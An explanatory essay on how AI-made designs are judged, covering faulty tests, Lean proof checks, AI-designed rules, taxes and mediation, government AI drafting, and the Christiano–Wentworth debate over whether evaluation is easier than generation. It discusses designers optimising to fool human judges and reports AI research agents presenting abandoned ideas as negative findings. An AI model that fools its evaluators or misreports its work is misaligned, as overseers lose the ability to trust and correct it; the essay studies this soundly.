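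A test can also reject a good program. One of Bun's tests used a file with 25,000 levels of nested data and passed only if Bun reported an error, because the old version could not read a file nested that deeply. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file correctly and failed the test. OpenAI found more faulty tests in its 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of programming tasks that developers use to compare AI models. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, so a low score on those tasks may reflect a mistake by the person who wrote the test.

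### What a proof checker guarantees

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Georgiev and colleagues used both in their work on Kakeya sets. Imagine a cubic grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and a line that leaves the grid on one face re-enters on the opposite one. A Kakeya set is a collection of points that contains a complete line in every possible direction, and mathematicians want the smallest one. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction showing that the smallest set has at most

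p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 5, this means that 53 of the 125 points are enough.

The researchers asked Deep Think, another Google system, to derive formulas and proofs for promising constructions. They then compared the formulas with the actual point counts for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence, but it could not show that a formula holds for all primes. To be certain, they had a third system, AlphaProof, rewrite a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

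An author working in Lean writes out the definitions, the statement to be proved and every step of the argument. The software checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked. The author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", but anyone can search for these gaps. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI published in August contain no such gaps. If a complete proof passes and the checking software works correctly, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands the idea behind it.

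The check does not show that the formal statement matches what people meant. Fermat's last theorem, for example, states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive" when writing this in Lean, an AI could disprove the statement in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The disproof would pass the check, but it would not disprove Fermat's theorem. Mathematicians would spot this mistake at once, but definitions in current research can run to many pages, and an error in one of them is harder to see.

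Formal checking also used to be hard to get. When Georgiev and colleagues moved to four dimensions in 2025, they checked the proof by hand because it involved more advanced mathematics than AlphaProof could handle and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. Most took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

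International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claimed results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which computing tasks are hard even to solve approximately. Outside mathematicians have not confirmed these results, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. OpenAI warns that manuscripts without a Lean proof may contain errors.

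A Lean proof greatly reduces the work of checking such a manuscript, because a referee no longer has to follow the whole argument, which few people can do for a major result. She only has to check that the final statement and the definitions it uses match the problem that mathematicians had in mind. But she may not learn why the result is true. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports the advisory group's view that publication starts a process, because people need time to understand the work and connect it with what they already know.

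The farmers could use a proof checker too. They could specify a minimum share of water for each farm, and the AI could try to prove that the automatic gates will deliver it whenever the river is above a certain level. If the proof passes the check, it covers every order in which the gates might open, which no simulation could do. The farmers then know that the gates' rules meet the specification for the river as the AI modelled it, though the real river may behave differently. They still have to decide whether a guaranteed minimum share is worth giving up their yearly meeting, which the specification does not mention.

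## How have AI-designed institutions and laws been judged?

A computer can count the triangles in a network, but it has no comparable test for whether a tax or a rule for sharing money is good. Researchers have used AI systems to design such rules and judged the results by votes, social welfare formulas and ratings. Governments that draft rules with AI mostly rely on officials and lawyers to read the text.

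### A sharing rule that players voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried to have an AI design a rule that most people would vote for. Four people played an online game for real money. In each round, every player received some coins, put as many as they liked into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players. One "head" player received 10 coins every round. The three "tail" players each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, and this amount stayed the same throughout the game.

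The game resembles repair work on a shared canal. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but under some rules each person does better by letting the others contribute. For example, each coin a player puts into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but if the rule splits the fund equally, that player gets back only 0.4 of a coin.

The researchers chose three rival rules that correspond to familiar political positions. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gives everything earns more than a rich player who gives half. Suppose the head player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and each tail player contributes both of his coins. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

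| Rule | Head player gets back | Each tail player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule had a weakness when people played under it. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but left the players very unequal. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players soon learned to contribute, but head players did not increase their contributions, which left less for everyone to share.

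To give the AI enough practice, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players. Using about 4,000 records from pilot games, these virtual players learned to predict how many coins a person would contribute next, given what everyone had contributed and received so far. They also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much the rule had paid them relative to the coins they started with. The researchers therefore set the probability of voting for rule A over rule B at

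P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (S_A − S_B)))

where S is the player's payout divided by their starting coins, added up over the ten rounds. A lead of 1 gives about an 80 per cent chance of a vote for A. One extra coin matters as much to a player who starts with 2 as five extra coins do to a player who starts with 10.

The AI then adjusted its rule 10,000 times to win as many of these simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had been the strongest in a tournament among virtual players. The researchers tested the adjusted rule on new people, used their games to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

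The final rule mostly paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The researchers deliberately gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds, so its rule depended only on current contributions and could be described in words.

To test the AI's rule, the researchers had new groups of four play ten rounds under it and ten under a rival rule, then vote on which to play again for more money. A rule's chance of being used matched its share of the vote (75 per cent if three of the four players chose it), so nobody had a reason to vote against their real preference.

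| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 62% |

The AI's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the games in which players' starting coins were more equal. When starting coins were most unequal, the AI's rule received 47.4 per cent of the vote, which is not reliably different from a tie. In these games, where sharing was hardest, the AI had therefore not improved on a principle that philosophers already knew.

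The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour on virtual players and earned £2 for each vote they won. In their games, where tail players started with 4 coins, the referees were less willing than the AI to give the head player a low payout, and they gave too little to tail players who contributed generously. The comparison was fair in that the referees and the AI had the same goal, but an hour's practice did not make the referees experts in designing institutions. Koster and colleagues point out that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which referees were human.

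### What a majority vote measures

The vote measures which of two rules more people would rather play under again after trying both. This is a much better test than the simulated votes, because the virtual voters might not have voted as real people would. The players could also recognise a rule they liked by playing under it, without having to state what makes a division fair.

But a vote doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose that under a new water rule, 600 farms each grow one more tonne of wheat and the other 400 each grow three tonnes less. The rule wins the vote by 60 per cent to 40, although the basin as a whole loses 600 tonnes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They consider this less of a problem in their game, where the poorer players were the majority, and suggest changing the AI's objective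 to protect minorities, as laws often do.

The head player could also protect herself somewhat in the game by refusing to contribute. The AI trained on self-interested players found a rule that paid mostly the three tail players, who could outvote her. The rule still lost the vote, even in the most unequal games, because real head players soon stopped contributing, which hurt the tail players too. Downstream farmers in Nepal had similar power when upstream farmers needed their labour for repairs. Automatic gates would take that power away, so an upstream majority could vote itself more water without losing anyone's help.

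The length of the trial also matters. The whole game took 20 to 30 minutes. If a rule destroys cooperation within ten rounds, it also lowers payouts in those rounds, and players can vote against it. The farmers risk a slower loss of cooperation, which would not show in a vote after one summer. By the time the loss became visible, the rules might have changed what the voters want.

Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way to develop policies, not as a proposal to let an AI govern. They would leave elected representatives to decide whether to adopt a policy.

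### Taxes for simulated citizens

The best-known experiment with AI-designed taxes used software agents as taxpayers. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more from building than others. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximize its own score. Coins raise the score, but by less the more the agent already has, and work lowers it.

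Another AI, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income band at the start of each of ten tax years. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner and the agents learn together, because changing the taxes changes the agents' incentives, which in turn changes which taxes work best.

The researchers wrote the planner's objective themselves, in two versions. The first is an average of how well off the agents are, with more weight on those who earn less. The second is

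social welfare = equality × productivity

They compared the planner's taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where each agent makes a single choice about how much to work, the planner's taxes nearly matched the formula's. This was a useful check because economic theory already supplies the right answer there. In the trading economy with four agents, the planner beat Saez's formula by over 8 per cent on the first objective and over 12 per cent on the second. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

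The formula did worse because it does not account for how one person's response to a tax affects other people. In the simulation, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone when taxed at a higher rate, so the poorest agents, who sold those materials, also lost income.

In the four-agent economy, the planner's taxes looked strange, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the bands just below and above. Zheng and colleagues say these environments are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules. The agents learned to game the taxes by earning a lot in one year and little in the next, so more of their income fell into low-tax bands. The planner's taxes still achieved the highest welfare, as the researchers had defined it.

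Which tax scores best depends on that definition. Saez's taxes always scored higher than a simplified version of US federal income tax on the first objective, but often scored lower on the second. An earlier account of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that the AI's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, compared with no taxes. Multiplying the two gives 1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31, a gain of 31 per cent. But someone who cared more about productivity might multiply equality by the fourth power of productivity. The same result would then be 1.47 × 0.89⁴ = 0.92, a loss of 8 per cent. The researchers can't settle which formula to use by running more simulations.

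Another weakness is that the simulated citizens have no neighbours to help and no reputation to lose, so a tax could not damage trust between them. Zheng and colleagues write that their results are not ready for use as real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), likewise does not endorse using its learned policies in real policymaking.

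More recently, researchers have used a language model as the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's, by raising equality without a large loss of productivity. The test was again a simulation, intended to be more realistic than earlier ones based on fixed rules.

Language models can make simulated citizens more lifelike, but the results are still hard to trust. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the rules of interaction, such as who acts first, who receives what information and when an agent may leave, can alter the collective outcome even if the agents' preferences, payoffs and identities stay the same. A tax that beats the alternatives in one simulated market could therefore do worse than them in another with different rules. The paper recommends varying these rules as a standard test, and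 treats such simulations as an easy way to generate hypotheses about which details of an institution matter.

### Statements that a group can endorse

Before anyone designs a rule, a group has to agree on what it wants. The Habermas Machine, another DeepMind system, is meant to help with this. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then tries to write a statement that the whole group can endorse.

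It does this by holding a simulated election. One language model writes candidate statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. A voting procedure combines the predicted rankings so that nearly identical statements do not split the vote. The real participants then rank the best candidates and criticize the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the system, credits the simulated election with most of the endorsement the system's statements receive. It also warns that the second model may predict less accurately for people who do not naturally write in standard English, which would distort their simulated votes.

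The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one member acted as the mediator and wrote statements for the other five. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals. The AI's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, though people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

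In further experiments without human mediators, people preferred the statement revised after the criticisms to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of comparisons. The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to the minority's opinions, using a measure of where each text stood between agreement and disagreement. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

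People's own opinions moved closer together. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not become more united. The researchers repeated the main experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population and again found more agreement. They found no evidence that a slant in the AI's statements had caused the shifts.

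However, agreement is not evidence that a group is right. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Their online citizens' assembly also left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. If every farmer wrongly believed that the river would never fall below a certain level, they could all endorse a statement that relied on that belief. A high rating shows that the statement expresses what the group now thinks, but not what will happen if somebody acts on it.

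### Government drafting

Governments have so far used AI more to write rules than to search for new ones. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing work. According to notes of a meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that it did not need perfect or even very good rules: "We want good enough." He also said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted a complete version ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea.

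In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a formal proposal for a new rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become part of federal regulations. The presenter expected staff to deal with errors, and one staff member concluded that their job would be to proofread. Fewer people would be available to help, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, but the public could not yet assess it because it was still unpublished at the time of the report.

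Once a rule has been drafted in the United States, the agency must normally publish the proposal, invite public comments, respond to them and justify the final rule. A court may still strike the rule down, as the lawyer Jordan Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. Comments can supply knowledge that neither the AI nor the officials had, for example from someone who has repaired pipelines for thirty years. In July 2026, Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) relayed a warning from former federal officials that courts might overturn actions associated with AI.

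In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher writes that an agency lawyer can check an AI's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but that it is much harder to verify that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision. He argues that agencies should not use AI where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the analysis themselves.

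This may rule out having AI summarise thousands of public comments, because an official might have to read them all to find out whether the AI had missed an important one. Ascher suggests testing the AI on past rules, where the agency can compare the AI's summary with one that staff have already made. This would show how well the AI usually does, but the agency could still miss an important comment on a new rule.

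McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, reports that Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. The software scans existing rules and guidance for passages that agencies could streamline. The target is a worrying proxy because officials can count how much text they have removed without learning what each passage did. McQue reports no measured effects on the people the rules covered.

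Vermont state legislator Monique Priestley used language models to research how other states protect the data they hold. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on California law. Priestley says she has another person look at whatever she develops with AI. Policy staff have told her they worry that lobbyists could give a committee AI-written text that becomes law without any lawyer reviewing it, though she knows of no case where this has happened.

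The law professor Ryan Calo, whom McQue interviewed, adds that language models learn from existing laws, so they may push new ones towards past practice. This would make a draft easier for lawyers to assess, but less likely to contain the unfamiliar rules that attract people to using AI as a designer.

Outside the United States, legislatures and ministries have mostly given AI narrower jobs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes several:

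- New Zealand's drafting office tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.
- Italy's Senate groups similar amendments with AI so that staff can compare them faster, and a project in the lower house checks bills against drafting standards.
- Brazil's lower house uses AI to analyse and classify legislative documents, and is giving staff a chatbot and easier access to commercial models.
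- In Britain, an AI tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. The government puts the cost at £240, followed by 22 hours of checks by experts.

The British experts' 22 hours of checking comes to 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so they must have looked at the themes or at a sample. Stokel-Walker gives no similar figure for the time staff spend correcting an AI-drafted bill, so a 20-minute draft does not show that an agency has saved any time. Neither he nor ProPublica reports anyone measuring the effects of an AI-drafted rule after it came into force.

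The clearest measured effect in these accounts comes from Estonia, where a member of the public built an AI tool that detected a flaw in legislation on online casinos. The flaw had let casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Ordinary drafting and review had evidently missed it. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

### How each check would serve the farmers

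If the river-basin farmers had to judge the automatic gates, how they judged them would affect which of their three aims they considered. One of those aims is cooperation, which they never mentioned to the AI.

| Check | Harvest | Low running cost | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote after a trial | Yes, if the trial includes a dry year | Yes, if the farmers pay the bills during the trial | Only if it declines during the trial |
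| Welfare formula in a simulation | Yes, as far as the simulation is accurate | Yes, as far as the simulation is accurate | Only if someone puts it in the formula and can simulate it |
| Ratings of a written statement | Only what the farmers expect | Only what the farmers expect | Yes, if somebody raises it |
| Lawyer's review | Only legal rights to water | Only legal duties to pay | Only duties already in law |

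A welfare formula is the best of the four for comparing many designs on the two aims the farmers have stated, but it is almost useless for judging the one they left out. A lawyer might notice that the gates abolish a yearly meeting that the basin's founding agreement requires. But if the meeting is only a custom, she has no legal reason to object.

Written opinions are the farmers' best chance of discovering the missing aim before they build anything. One older farmer may write that she would miss the meeting, and others may realise that they would too. But if only one farmer in fifty thinks of it, most groups of five will never hear it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could handle a thousand opinions at once. Somebody would then almost certainly mention the meeting, but a statement that weights each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it might barely include it.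 Whether the other farmers see the remark and change their minds matters more than how many people made it at first.

The farmers could also combine the methods by collecting opinions first, adding cooperation to the list of aims, having a lawyer read the proposed rules, and trying the gates on one branch of the canal before voting. Each step would cover something the others miss, but a trial of a year or two would be too short to show what happens to habits over a generation.

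People have occasionally judged and revised an institution over that length of time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how the United States took 20 years to change its system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant was expected to give them. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation with patients and experts, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

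## Is judging a design easier than making one?

When people vote on a rule, test a program or review a draft law, they assume they can tell whether a design is good even if they could not have made a good one themselves. Jan Leike, who worked with Paul Christiano on the 2017 experiments in learning from human preferences, later built a research plan at OpenAI on this assumption. Under the plan, AI systems would do much of the AI safety research and people would concentrate on checking it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks that we care about".

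Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, uses everyday cases to argue that judging is easier than making. Spectators can see who is winning a football match although they could never play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee than the employee spends working, yet they learn enough to do better than promoting and firing people at random.

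Christiano finds it easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and thinks a mediocre researcher can recognise an important idea that she would never have had. He also says that testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. For software, he adds that the judge should be able to run the program, ask why it works as it does, and see good tests.

Leike's most precise evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are less impressed by the conference's experiments, because about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. These two figures imply that each committee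 accepted roughly 23 per cent of papers. If they had chosen those papers at random, they would have agreed on 65 per cent of decisions. The reviews therefore provided some information about the papers, but much less than the 77 per cent suggests.

### Problems that are easy to check by definition

Leike also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose the farmers want a timetable that gives each of the 1,000 farms one of ten watering days. Some pairs of farms must not water on the same day, perhaps because they share a narrow channel. A computer can check a finished timetable almost instantly, since there are at most 499,500 pairs to check. But there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible timetables, and no known method quickly finds a valid one for every set of restrictions.

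Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. Loosely, a problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Problems that a computer can also solve quickly form the class P. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, which would mean some solutions are quick to check but not to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the result. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible.

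Anyone who has a reliable check can also use it to make things, as AlphaEvolve does. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that making differs from judging in the effort of searching for a candidate that passes. The search is even harder in creative work, because the result must be new as well as good. But the judge of creative work has only an impression of quality, not an exact test, so picking the candidate she likes best raises the expected quality but does not guarantee a good result.

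John Wentworth objects that the argument from NP is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those problems are hard to solve, but this doesn't show how many of the problems people care about have solutions that are easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, since engineers need years to build it but anyone can quickly see whether it works. However, a visitor who can see that the photographs load still can't tell whether the site is leaking her password.

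### A program, a refrigerator and a desk

Wentworth also gives an example in which making is easier than judging. Anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as a single line that prints "hello". But no method can determine for every program whether it halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To judge whether it halts, someone would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

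Christiano replied that this compares an easy case of making with the hardest cases of judging. Someone who has to build a pile of sand more than six inches high can make it twelve. A judge given a pile 6.0000001 inches high would need extremely precise instruments to be sure it qualifies, but she can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a client who orders a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. The farmers could also reject any rules they can't understand, but they would then lose some good designs, including the unfamiliar ones that made an AI designer attractive.

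Sending back unclear work doesn't help when a judge is confident and wrong, and Wentworth expects a designer who is trying to fool the judge to look for those cases. Christiano answered that somebody else can point out the trick. He had looked at entries in a contest for programs with deliberately hidden flaws, and found that laypeople could recognise the flaws fairly easily once someone showed them. Wentworth doubts that this is good evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the cases where pointing out the flaw doesn't work. He also points to juries, which he considers very unreliable even though each side's lawyer can expose the other's mistakes. An AI might be a better critic than a lawyer, but people would need some reason to trust it.

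The argument about complexity continued in the comments on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, with choosing a refrigerator as the example. Wentworth wants the refrigerator that is best by his long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a formal test for that. Even a perfect simulation of him would not be enough, because what he says he values and what he chooses can both differ from his long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one model was best, he could not tell whether its assumptions about him were right. He concludes that most real-world problems are outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently.

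A commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the mathematical sense. Some problems that are probably outside NP, such as counting all the valid timetables for the farms, can be stated exactly, and a slow computer program could eventually solve them. But nobody can write even a slow program to choose Wentworth's refrigerator. If he could write a formula that scored refrigerators quickly, he could easily choose by scoring every model in the shop and buying the best.

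Given this reply, complexity theory can't show that the refrigerator is hard to judge, but it can't support Leike's claim about refrigerators or constitutions either. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares AI tasks with complexity classes, though it cautions that the comparison is not a formal equivalence. Under this comparison, an answer can be hard to find but easy to check for someone who has the right extra information, as a map of the canals might help a farmer check a claim about leaks. The paper sets aside a group of tasks that have no efficient check.

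Wentworth's wider objection is that people often miss faults even in things they have already bought. He expects that if he researched almost any item in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only then realized that the screen's position was forcing him to hold his head at an awkward angle. Since buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

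Several readers were unconvinced by Wentworth's argument. One pointed out that he can tell that a chair is comfortable, that a bottle doesn't leak and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, though he could make none of them. Another, who shares much of Christiano's outlook, said that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim, because Christiano claims only that judging is easier than making, not that it is easy. A refrigerator's hidden faults would count against that claim only if noticing them were harder than building a better refrigerator from scratch. Christiano did not join the discussion, but Mark Xu wrote there that Christiano doesn't think judging is generally easy and considers it hard, for example, to tell whether someone is good at their job.

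The comparative claim is more plausible, but it helps the farmers with only part of their decision. If judging rules is easier than writing them, the farmers have a reason to assess an AI's rules instead of writing their own. They could also keep their current rules, however. To know that the automatic gates would be better, they have to judge the gates correctly, and they may still be unable to do that even if designing the gates would have been harder.

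People successfully delegate work they could not do themselves. Jonathan Paulson pointed out in the comments on Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that no individual could design a whole iPhone. Wentworth agrees that delegation can work, but credits other protections more than the client's own judgement. Doctors, for example, have some idea when another doctor is getting it wrong, while patients are easily fooled by placebos. Buying a standardised product also protects many clients.

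His uncle, who is in the septic business, had neither protection when he hired someone to write an app to track his customers. He could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell which developers were competent. Rules for a particular river are also custom-made, as the app was.

### Does a slightly better judge help?

Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about what happens as judges improve. Wentworth asks people to imagine every possible ten-page proposal. He argues that only a small fraction of those that look good to a reader are good, because being good is a demanding extra condition. Someone who accepts whatever looks good will therefore nearly always accept something bad. A more careful reader would be fooled by fewer bad proposals, but these would still vastly outnumber the good ones unless her judgment were almost perfect.

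Christiano thinks it is obviously wrong that a judge's skill matters so little until she is nearly perfect. By the same counting, almost every persuasive proposal by a human would be bad, however clever its author. Nobody picks proposals at random from all the persuasive texts that could exist, so he thinks it is more useful to ask who or what writes them, and how. Wentworth agreed that they had found a point on which the larger disagreement depends.

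The role of the proposals' origin is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a judge accepts every sound design but also misses a share m of the flawed ones. If a share g of the designs she receives are sound, the share of sound designs among those she accepts is

g / (g + (1 − g) × m)

The table shows this share for two sources of designs.

| Flawed designs that the judge misses | If half of the designs she receives are sound | If one in a million is sound |
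|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Even a mediocre judge is useful when the designs come from the better source, and every improvement makes her more useful, but with the worse source, a judge who becomes ten times more careful is still wrong almost every time she approves a design. Christiano's view fits a designer who is mostly trying to do good work, while Wentworth's fits a search through everything that might win approval. Nobody has measured where today's AI designers fall between the two when they design institutions.

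*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives some support to Christiano. In its simulation, a judge chose the best-looking of many candidates. The average gain in true quality was proportional to the correlation between her ratings and the truth, with no threshold below which judging was useless. With 4,096 candidates, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2 per cent of a perfect judge's gain.

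But the candidates in this simulation were not adapting to the judge. The same paper argues that human raters and other substitutes for an exact test all fail when a designer optimises against them hard enough. An average can also be the wrong thing to measure. Wentworth's main worry about AI systems is that one essential property may be hard to check, which alone would make it unsafe to delegate the work. For example, the automatic gates could perform well on average because they share water well in ordinary years, but still jam open in a flood and cause farms to be washed away.

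### Qualities that buyers never discover

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality, which helps describe Wentworth's desk. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can assess before paying, from experience goods, whose quality she learns by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality she cannot determine even after using them. If a surgeon removes a healthy appendix, for example, the patient may recover well and never find out that the operation was unnecessary.

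Leike uses smartphones as an example of a product that is easy to judge, and nutritional supplements as one that is hard. People can compare the memory of two smartphones in a shop and learn about the battery within a week. But a buyer of supplements would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out whether a pill contains what is on the label. Leike notes that markets for hard-to-judge products often fill up with low-quality ones.

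A circuit is close to a search good, since an engineer can simulate it and measure a sample before ordering a million. A building is mostly an experience good. Its residents soon learn whether the kitchen is dark or the neighbours are noisy, though they may never learn whether it would survive an earthquake. A constitution is largely a credence good. Citizens will notice a corrupt court or a deadlocked parliament, but they can't rerun history under a different constitution to see whether their country would have done better.

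Testing or comparing many cases can reveal some qualities that individual buyers cannot see. A laboratory can test the supplements, and Ostrom learned something about permanent headworks in Nepal by comparing more than 200 irrigation systems, which no single village could have done. The farmers have no such comparison for a new kind of gate. If they install the gates and neighbours stop helping one another, they will not know whether the gates caused it.

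### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of the gap between judging and making come from language models. Researchers compare how well a model answers questions with how well it recognises correct answers, and recognising them is usually easier. The gap depends on the task, though. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts to control how much of the material the models had seen. Models were reliably better at judging these facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure. The paper also cites earlier work in which models seemed better at producing things than at judging them.

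*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) is closer to the farmers' situation. It contrasts judging a particular answer with listing every acceptable answer in advance, which it describes as a form of making. It studies the acceptable answers that language models leave off their lists without warning. In the same way, the farmers left cooperation off their list of aims.

These studies are about models judging answers, so they provide little evidence about how well people judge an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues tested that more directly. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one question per agent. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original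 papers then reviewed the results.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had completed all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The other found the choice of experiments bizarre. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

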